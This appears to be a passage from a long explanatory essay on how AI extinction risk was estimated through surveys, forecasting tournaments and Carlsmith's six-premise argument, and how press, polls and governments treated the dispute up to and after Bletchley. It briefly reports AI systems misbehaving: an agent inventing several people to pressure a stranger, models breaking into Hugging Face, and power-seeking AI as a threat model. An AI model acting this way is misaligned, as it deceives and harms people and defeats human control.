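AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 on a much larger scale. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, wrote to researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals and offered each a $50 reward. They received 2,778 responses, which was 15% of the people they could reach. This time every participant got one of three versions of the extinction question:

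| What might cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Answers | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The averages are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of participants put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

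The second row of the table should not be higher than the first. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from losing control cannot be more likely than extinction from all causes involving AI. When the same pattern appeared in 2022, AI Impacts suggested that it might be chance, since different people answered each version of the question. Chance became a much less plausible explanation when the pattern appeared again in 2023 with several times as many people. The 2023 averages differed by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred surveys. A more likely explanation is that naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine, so people judge it more probable.

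Wording had an even larger effect on predictions about timing. Some participants were given dates and estimated the probability that machines would outperform humans at every task by then. Their combined answers reached 50% after 34 years. Others were given probabilities and estimated the dates, and their combined answers reached 50% after 17 years. Combining both groups' answers put the 50% date at 2047. When Grace and her colleagues asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date moved to 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close, and the researchers could not explain why they were nearly 70 years apart.

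The results help assess Chris Manning's claim, made during the dispute over the extinction statement, that a large, quiet majority of the field did not share the fear. In this survey, 58% of participants gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, a risk most people would find frightening in any other technology. But 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Many participants held both views, so dividing the field into optimists and pessimists is misleading.

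Some survey participants also evidently saw a real chance of disaster and wanted to continue anyway. Only 35% thought slower progress would be better for humanity's future, and 38% preferred faster progress. These results count against the Noema essay's inference that most researchers must consider extinction remote because they would not want to stop their work.

### Who chose to answer

About 85% of the invited researchers never replied, and the results would overstate concern if worried researchers were more likely to take part. Among participants, 38% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. If people with that view were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up only about 23% of the field.

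A self-selected audience can differ greatly from the field. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* answered a slightly altered version of the first question in the table, and its median answer before the talk was 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. However, the Harvard question specified "unimpeded" AI development, and more than two years of rapid progress separated the surveys.

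In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, gave several reasons for thinking her sample was much better than that. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Only about 10% said they had a particular interest in the social effects of superhuman machines. Among those who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median estimate of the risk was also 5%. This last result is the most convincing, because people who have hardly thought about a danger are unlikely to join a survey to publicise it.

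Some people did stay away because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions because, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought many of them took the perspective of "AI-doomers". Margaret Mitchell, a critic of the pause letter, ignored her invitation as she would any request for work from a stranger, and pointed out that the survey had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. AI Impacts had received money from groups that support work on existential risk. Grace replied that she had little reason to bend the results to please anyone, because such funding was easy to find and much of the money raised for the survey went to participants.

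*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a survey of more than 4,000 researchers by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, asked what worried them most about AI and found little concern about extinction. This result is compatible with Grace's survey, because someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction may still worry more about misinformation, which is certain to happen. In Grace's survey, 86% considered false information a substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other danger listed. Together, the surveys suggest that most researchers took extinction seriously but did not consider it their biggest worry.

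Grace also conceded that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Participants may have been thinking of a permanent dictatorship or another way people could lose control of their future. Headlines in January 2024 that gave AI a 5% chance of wiping out humanity were more specific than the survey answers.

### A tournament about the end of the world

AI researchers know how AI works but have no special skill at prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to compare them with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting contests. Between June and October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the danger from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other causes. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists, about 30 of them in AI. Ezra Karger and his colleagues published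 the results in July 2023.

Participants made forecasts on their own and then discussed them in teams, writing down their reasons and revising their figures over four stages. The Institute gave prizes for good explanations. It could not wait until 2100 to find out who was right, so it also asked everyone to predict what the other participants would say, and rewarded those who came closest. Rose Hadshar summarised the median forecasts for AI:

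| | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The tournament counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction. This is partly why its figures were low, since an AI takeover that left most people alive would not count. Sceptics argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would gain little from hunting them down. Others replied that it could kill them without trying, for example by cooling the planet to suit its machines.

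The specialists and superforecasters disagreed much more about how dangerous AI was than about whether it deserved more attention. The specialists thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, but both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers.

Neither group was a neutral sample. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 42% of the specialists, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meeting. The effective altruism movement tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and treats AI as one of the greatest dangers. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been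 the most worried.

The participants who best predicted the others' answers gave lower estimates of the risk. In the top fifth, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI specialists, of whom there were only five. Nobody has shown that people who are good at guessing others' opinions are also good at predicting the distant future, so these lower estimates don't clearly favour the sceptics. The superforecasters did well at predicting answers mainly because they predicted each other's accurately, and they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

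### Why so few people changed their minds

After four months of discussion, in which participants could earn money by persuading others, the two groups still disagreed almost as much as before. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, thought this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially. They thought it made more sense if people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions where they would never be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

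One participant gave a more mundane explanation, recalling that comments often took more than a week to arrive, teammates' notes were hasty and hard to follow, and most teammates used anonymous usernames.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent tester would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even so, they expected the answer to narrow the gap of 20 percentage points by only about one point.

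The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a great fall in population or widespread misery in that period. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) called this one of the study's most thought-provoking conclusions. Many of the sceptics evidently thought AI could be harmful, but they also thought that the world changes slowly and that a claim about extinction within a lifetime needs extraordinary evidence. The worried group relied more on arguments about what a more intelligent agent could do.

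The tournament's own figures show something similar. Among participants who answered a later questionnaire, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% and specialists put it at 2%, a ninefold difference. When the organisers told them to assume that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070, their estimates rose to 1% and 6% for extinction by 2100, and were 3% and 7% for extinction by 2200. The questions with this assumption covered extinction from any cause, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the difference shrinks from ninefold to just over twofold as the time allowed for a disaster grows.

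### Multiplying six premises

Surveys and tournaments collect opinions without showing how people reached them. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith tried to calculate the risk step by step in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He considered the period up to 2070 and AI that is highly skilled, makes plans towards goals and understands its own situation. Each premise below assumes that the earlier ones are true:

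1. People are able to build such systems and can afford to.
2. They have strong incentives to do so.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in such ways, and cause great damage, perhaps more than $1 trillion.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
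6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

The chance that all six are true is the product of their probabilities. The next table gives Carlsmith's figures and shows how the product changes if every figure is ten percentage points lower or higher, except that the last one can rise only to 100%.

| Premise | Lower | Carlsmith | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| 2 | 70% | 80% | 90% |
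| 3 | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 4 | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| 5 | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 6 | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| **All six** | **1.6%** | **5.1%** | **12.7%** |

Hardly anyone could say confidently whether the third premise has a 30% or a 50% chance of being true. Together, small differences like this can change the total eightfold, which is as large as the gap between the superforecasters' and the specialists' estimates. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

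The method can also bias the estimate downward. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so a story with more steps tends to come out as less likely. Someone who gives each of six premises a cautious 60% ends up with less than 5%, perhaps without ever having judged the conclusion that improbable. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The total also leaves out disasters that do not follow these steps, such as a deliberate attack by people using AI. Still, the calculation is more useful than a bare percentage, because a critic can say which premise is wrong.

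### Do the numbers mean anything?

By the summer of 2023, people in the industry were asking each other for their p(doom), their own estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe. Published estimates now range from effectively zero (LeCun) to 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. It compared this with Hinton's 10–20%, Elon Musk's up to 20% and Amodei's 25%.

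These figures measure different things. Amodei was talking about things going very badly, which need not mean extinction. Hubinger's 10% is twice the survey median of 5% within 100 years, but it covers a much shorter period. If each risk were spread evenly over its period, his would be about 1% a year and the researchers' about 0.05%, a twentyfold difference.

Many researchers think these estimates have no basis. Dietterich told Scientific American that most participants in the AI Impacts survey had probably not analysed the risk carefully, and he wanted funding for research that would. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that an insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can estimate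 the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of physics, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI and no accepted theory from which to estimate the chance of one. They considered the figures little more than feelings expressed as numbers and thought governments should not base policy on them.

An experiment that accompanied the tournament supports them. Karger and his colleagues asked some college graduates to give the chance of extinction from AI as a percentage. Others saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X", and their estimates were nearly a million times lower. Grace doubted that this applied to her survey, because a researcher who believed in a one-in-a-million risk would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a fair reply about the researchers' median, but the experiment shows how unreliable some people's answers are when they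 have no settled view.

Grace's main defence was that nobody can avoid guessing. A government that speeds up or restricts a technology is guessing how much good and harm will follow, even if it never writes down a probability. She thought the rough guesses of thousands of informed people were often better than the unspoken guess of whoever made the decision. She did not consider the survey guesses reliable forecasts, but thought they were a reason to investigate the danger further.

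Her argument shows that decisions need some estimate, but not that they need a precise one. The dispute over the figures makes no difference to some decisions. By the airline standard that Price proposed for severe outcomes, even the superforecasters' 0.38% is 38,000 times too high, so both groups in the tournament should want precautions. The dispute matters much more for measures that do serious harm themselves. In the earlier example, a ten-year delay that would lead to ten million deaths had to cut the chance of extinction by more than one in 800, or 0.125 percentage points, to be worthwhile. That is about a twenty-fourth of a 3% risk, which seems possible to remove, but about a third of a 0.38% risk.

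### Almost everyone expected slower progress

Some of the tournament's shorter-term predictions have come due. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined 38 of its 172 questions in 2025. AI had advanced faster than either group expected, and the superforecasters had been further off. Four of the questions were about tests of AI's abilities:

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
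|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Over all 38 questions, however, the specialists were only about as accurate as the other group, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the specialists more so.

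Participants in the large AI Impacts survey also expected slower progress. In late 2023, they thought it would take 27 years before AI had an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. Claude helped to prove one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, three years later. Shorter-term forecasts also underestimated progress. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* describes a survey in which people predicted FrontierMath scores for the end of 2025. OpenAI's o3 model had already passed the median prediction by the end of 2024.

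In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most and predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of the year. The best models had reached 94% by September.

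Company leaders predicted the pace of progress most accurately, which gives some support to the people Andreessen had accused of exaggerating for profit. But these leaders knew about unreleased models and could influence the outcome, so their accuracy does not show that they are better judges of anything else.

The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened the group's forecasts. All the forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development a great deal. Before the update, even the forecaster with the earliest prediction gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their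 main evidence is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one laboratory. Such estimates are disputed, as the argument over Anthropic's productivity showed, and forecasts that changed this much in one update could lengthen again.

### Pace is not catastrophe

Fast progress bears most directly on Carlsmith's first two premises, that people can build capable, goal-directed AI and have strong reasons to. Someone who now considers both certain and leaves the other four figures unchanged gets

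0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 10%.

That is twice his original result, but most of the uncertainty remains. A mathematics test score cannot show whether AI will seek power or whether people would fail to stop it. The superforecasters' answers also imply that faster progress does not settle how dangerous AI is. They were badly wrong about the speed of AI, but even assuming that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070, they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at only 1%.

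The Forecasting Research Institute divided the tournament's participants into four groups by the accuracy of their short-term predictions, then compared the groups' estimates of the danger by 2100. It found almost no relationship between accuracy and these estimates, and the most accurate forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the rest.

Knowledge of the arguments may matter more. Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that they tended to see AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. Most agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the central idea in the argument for risk. The least worried experts knew the least about such ideas. Learning the arguments may have made people worried, but people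 who were already worried also had more reason to read about them. Familiarity cannot explain the whole disagreement, because the superforecasters discussed these arguments for months and remained unconvinced.

The pace of AI could still affect Carlsmith's later premises. If superhuman AI arrives in 2028 instead of 2047, researchers will have about two years instead of two decades to learn how to control it, which makes failure more likely. But AI might do much of the safety research in that time. Yudkowsky and OpenAI disagreed in 2023 about whether to rely on AI for this research.

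## How the press and governments presented the dispute, up to the Bletchley Park summit

Most people learned about the surveys, essays and open letters of 2023 from the news. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) studied 5,846 articles mentioning AI from the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. Coverage was already at a historic high before the launch, and it then rose tenfold. The articles increasingly centred on experts and political leaders and more often linked AI with danger.

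### Counting the headlines

Roe and Perkins (2023) collected 671 headlines that British news outlets published between 1 January and 30 May 2023 for *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*. They searched a database for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "artificial intelligence", then read the headlines and grouped them by theme. The monthly total rose from 38 in January to 195 in May.

| Theme | Headlines | Share | Example |
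|---|---|---|---|
| Impending danger | 248 | 37% | "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk" |
| Explanation | 173 | 26% | "Microsoft adds ChatGPT-like tech into search engine Bing" |
| Benefits | 89 | 13% | "Artificial intelligence 'will let us work four-day week', claims job expert" |
| Failures and misuse | 77 | 11% | "Mayor threatens to sue after ChatGPT claims he was jailed for bribery" |
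| Journalists' experiments | 28 | 4% | "I made ChatGPT my secretary for a week" |
| Humour | 24 | 4% | A report on ChatGPT's entry for the Eurovision Song Contest |
| Unclassified | 32 | 5% | "Me, myself and AI" |

Warnings of future danger outnumbered reports of failures and misuse by more than three to one, which gives some support to critics who thought the press neglected present harms. But the 37% includes warnings about lost jobs, so it does not measure coverage of extinction alone. The study ended on the day the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement, so it missed the coverage that followed. Roe and Perkins found little difference between left-wing and right-wing papers. They considered many headlines sensational, but that was their own judgement of the danger, since counting headlines cannot show whether a warning is exaggerated.

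A much larger study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), did separate extinction from other dangers. It examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, dated January 2022 to October 2024, that reported at least one negative effect of AI. About half (50.6%) mentioned harm to society, mostly economic harm or deception, and 32.9% mentioned legal problems and violations of rights. Privacy and discrimination each appeared in about 13%, and existential risk in only 7.2%. Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-wing ones (9.1% of articles compared with 6.8%).

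OpenAI's model GPT-4o did most of the sorting. It put about 15% of the 1,060 descriptions that the researchers had also sorted by hand in a plainly wrong category. Errors at that rate are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. A more serious limit is that an average over almost three years could hide a few weeks in 2023 when extinction dominated the front pages. The count also gives a passing mention of bias the same weight as a cover story about extinction.

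*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news coverage with research papers and found that journalists gave more weight to tangible harms, such as misinformation, than the papers did. This evidence doesn't support the idea that coverage of extinction displaced coverage of present harms in the news as a whole, though it may have done so in the headlines people remembered.

### Doomers, optimists and other labels

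Journalists often explained the disagreement by dividing people into two camps, commonly "doomers" and optimists. On 22 November 2023, Bloomberg's *AI Startup Cohere's CEO Slams Effective Altruism in Wake of OpenAI Drama* described an industry split between people who urged caution and people who wanted to "barrel ahead". It linked this split to the recent turmoil at OpenAI, where the board had fired Sam Altman and the company had rehired him five days later. The board said publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, which is not obviously a dispute about AI's dangers. The two camps also leave out many AI researchers, who in Grace's survey expected a good outcome but still saw a real chance of disaster.

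Another division was between AI safety, meaning the prevention of catastrophes, and AI ethics, meaning work on present harms. In a typical response from the ethics side, Lazar and colleagues replied to the extinction statement on 31 May, complaining among other things that it did not mention climate change. But these labels made the disagreement look wider than it was. Lazar and colleagues did not dismiss the danger, and people on both sides wanted independent audits and legal liability for AI companies.

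Some writers contrasted science with science fiction. On 1 March, Techdirt's *Overwhelmed By All The Generative AI Headlines?* (2023) mocked a TIME cover story warning that self-improving AI might wipe out humanity. It argued that there was a "strange synergy" between people who exaggerated AI's abilities and people who feared them. Goudarzi (2023) distinguished obvious effects, such as misinformation and plagiarism, from "science fictionish possibilities", such as systems that develop human-like abilities and use them for malign ends. But how strange an idea sounds is a poor guide to how likely it is. An AI agent that invents several people to pressure a stranger would have sounded like science fiction in May 2023, but AISI recorded one doing it three years later.

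The extinction statement and much of the press compared AI with nuclear weapons. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study that found comparisons to nuclear weapons or climate change in all three newspapers it examined. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, one British headline reported that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had told people not to be alarmist about AI while admitting that it "could be as dangerous as nuclear war". The nuclear comparison conveys the scale of the fear and suggests a remedy, since countries have limited nuclear weapons by treaty. But a bomb does not pursue a goal, so the comparison leaves out misalignment, the danger that worried Bengio and Yudkowsky most.

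### What the public thought

On 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the date on the pause letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% in total. YouGov asked 1,989 adults the same question on 20 November, after the extinction statement, the Munk Debate and the summit. Despite months of further warnings, the total had fallen slightly, to 43%. The first poll may have caught a brief peak of alarm after the letter.

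Poll answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In May, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, while 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure, according to The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future*. About 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 saw a threat, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters. A threat to humanity's future could be much milder than extinction, and agreeing that a threat exists is easier than saying that it worries you. YouGov's question is ambiguous in a different way, since someone may be "very concerned" because extinction seems likely, or because it would be terrible even though it seems very unlikely.

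In a follow-up poll in April, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of human extinction concerned more Americans than AI did. In Britain, however, where YouGov had been asking about threats to human survival for six years, the share of people who named AI as a top threat suddenly rose by ten points in 2023. Despite the coverage, many people had not followed the subject closely. Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) shows that 33% of Americans had heard or read "a lot" about AI by August, compared with 26% the previous December.

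By December 2024, the share of Americans who were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs. Among those who said they knew a great deal about AI, it was 49%. The poll predates the break-in at Hugging Face and the other incidents of 2026, so it does not measure reactions to them.

Local politicians in the United States were also thinking mostly about less dramatic dangers. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials in spring 2022 and another 504 in May and June 2023. Most expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation over the following decades. Support for government regulation rose between the two surveys, especially among Republicans, a majority of whom came to support it. The researchers could not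 prove that ChatGPT caused the rise, but the rise suggests that politicians could want rules without fearing extinction. Many of the officials also said they knew too little to make decisions about AI.

### Why the summit was about "frontier AI"

Britain's government chose a narrower subject for the first international summit on AI safety, which Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the summit's purpose as finding the next steps for "the safe development of frontier AI". Frontier AI meant general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones of the day, along with specialised systems that could do comparable harm.

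This choice largely decided which dangers the delegates would discuss. A program far from the frontier can still ruin someone's life by wrongly rejecting a loan application or misidentifying a suspect. On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals protested in an open letter to Sunak. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and trade union confederations representing tens of millions of workers. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes their complaint that the summit was a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote existential risks. The harms they said were already happening included "being fired from your job by algorithm" and being subjected to police software that researchers had discredited. They wanted the communities that AI harmed to have an equal say.

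Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, one of the letter's organisers, added that British government bodies were using automated systems that made errors and showed bias. This criticism was sharper than the general complaint about distraction, because the government could have fixed those systems without an international agreement. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge told Computer Weekly that the agenda also left out who would profit from AI and whether a few companies would become monopolies. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* accepted that governments should consider speculative threats to national security, but argued that wealthy funders and companies already gave the subject plenty of attention.

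Some people in the AI industry agreed with the protesters that extinction was a distraction. On the eve of the summit, Nick Clegg of Meta compared the fear of AI to past "moral panic" about video games, radio and the bicycle. Hogg (2023), in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*, reported that Clegg saw a "Dutch auction" in which critics tried to outdo each other with outlandish theories. Clegg recalled predictions from ten years earlier that self-driving vehicles would replace every truck driver by 2023, when America was instead short of drivers. According to The Independent, he still called the summit a "worthwhile endeavour", but did not want futuristic predictions to "crowd out" "proximate challenges" such as the use of AI in the 2024 elections.

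Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, had made a similar argument in June. *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd use’* (Mollman, 2023) quotes him calling debates about a takeover by superintelligence "an absurd use of our time and the public's mind space". He was more worried about fake accounts flooding social media and chatbots giving medical advice without a doctor's supervision. The flood of fake accounts was also the first danger in the pause letter, which he had criticised for dwelling on superintelligence.

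Clegg's and Gomez's remarks complicate the claim that AI companies promoted fears of extinction to avoid regulation, because both men ran or represented AI companies and wanted less talk of extinction. They also had a commercial interest in this. Meta, for example, published its models' weights, and strict rules for powerful models might have prevented it from doing so. The civil society groups used the distraction objection to demand rules for AI already in use, while Clegg used it partly to warn against regulating too early. He also preferred regulating particular uses of AI to regulating the technology itself, and rules of that kind would have covered some of what the groups wanted.

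The summit also had defenders. The writer Calum Chace thought it took political courage to keep longer-term risks on the agenda when so many pressure groups wanted to discuss something else. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) gave a less flattering explanation, that vague long-term risks may unite governments more easily than divisive present problems. This seems plausible, since China and the United States could both oppose an AI that escaped human control but were unlikely to agree about surveillance or free speech.

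Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, thought the summit was a good idea that the government had carried out well. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he placed himself in a middle group who saw a series of separate dangers, each manageable with its own measures. He also warned about distraction, noting that governments had once prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came and had paid less attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal data every day.

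Martin's example supports the distraction objection better than most of the evidence its supporters offered, because it concerns how governments spent their effort rather than how newspaper readers felt. But his view that the dangers are separate has become harder to hold since 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in an incident that was both a failure to control them and a cyberattack.

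### What the governments agreed

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They covered both sides of the dispute. They noted that AI was already in use in housing, employment and justice, and called fairness, privacy, accountability and the reduction of bias "critically important". They also warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, but did not use the words "extinction" or "existential". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and problems of control.

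However, the governments did not treat the two kinds of danger equally. For present harms, they welcomed existing work by other international bodies. For frontier AI, they planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies and safety tests, and support a research network. The protesters therefore won recognition of their concerns but little new action on them. The plans for frontier AI were also modest, since they set no limits on training and let each country choose its own rules.

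On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, discussed safety testing with ten companies. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI among the companies. Martin thought both agreements contained little detail, but he valued the promise of further meetings because officials and companies work to deadlines.

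### From Bletchley to Paris and back

Britain and the United States each announced a government institute to test advanced models during the week of the summit. Britain's later became the AI Security Institute. The governments also backed a scientific review chaired by Bengio. Its first full report, the *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, covered fraud, bias and biological weapons as well as loss of control, and found that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks from their models.

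Governments' emphasis changed at the Paris summit of February 2025. France called it the AI Action Summit and emphasised investment, jobs and AI in the public interest. The American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The final declaration gave little attention to catastrophic risks, and neither the United States nor Britain signed it. Later that week, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Governments were turning away from existential risk, but they did not simply turn to the harms that concerned the Bletchley protesters instead.

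On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, returned to the question of control. He told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he proposed that countries agree on four things:

- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
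- Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI should benefit the public and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

He hopes the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, will sign a "Manchester Compact" along these lines in November 2027, at the end of Britain's year as chair.

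Burnham had much better evidence than Sunak did in 2023, because the government now had its own experts and three years of their tests. The AI Security Institute had told him that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control it, but that this was not certain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham could also point to a cyberattack that had disrupted Britain's welfare department the week before, which he said AI tools had enabled.

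The obstacle is the United States, home to most of the companies whose models worry him. According to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), Britain's institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart. In September, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that the country already had one.
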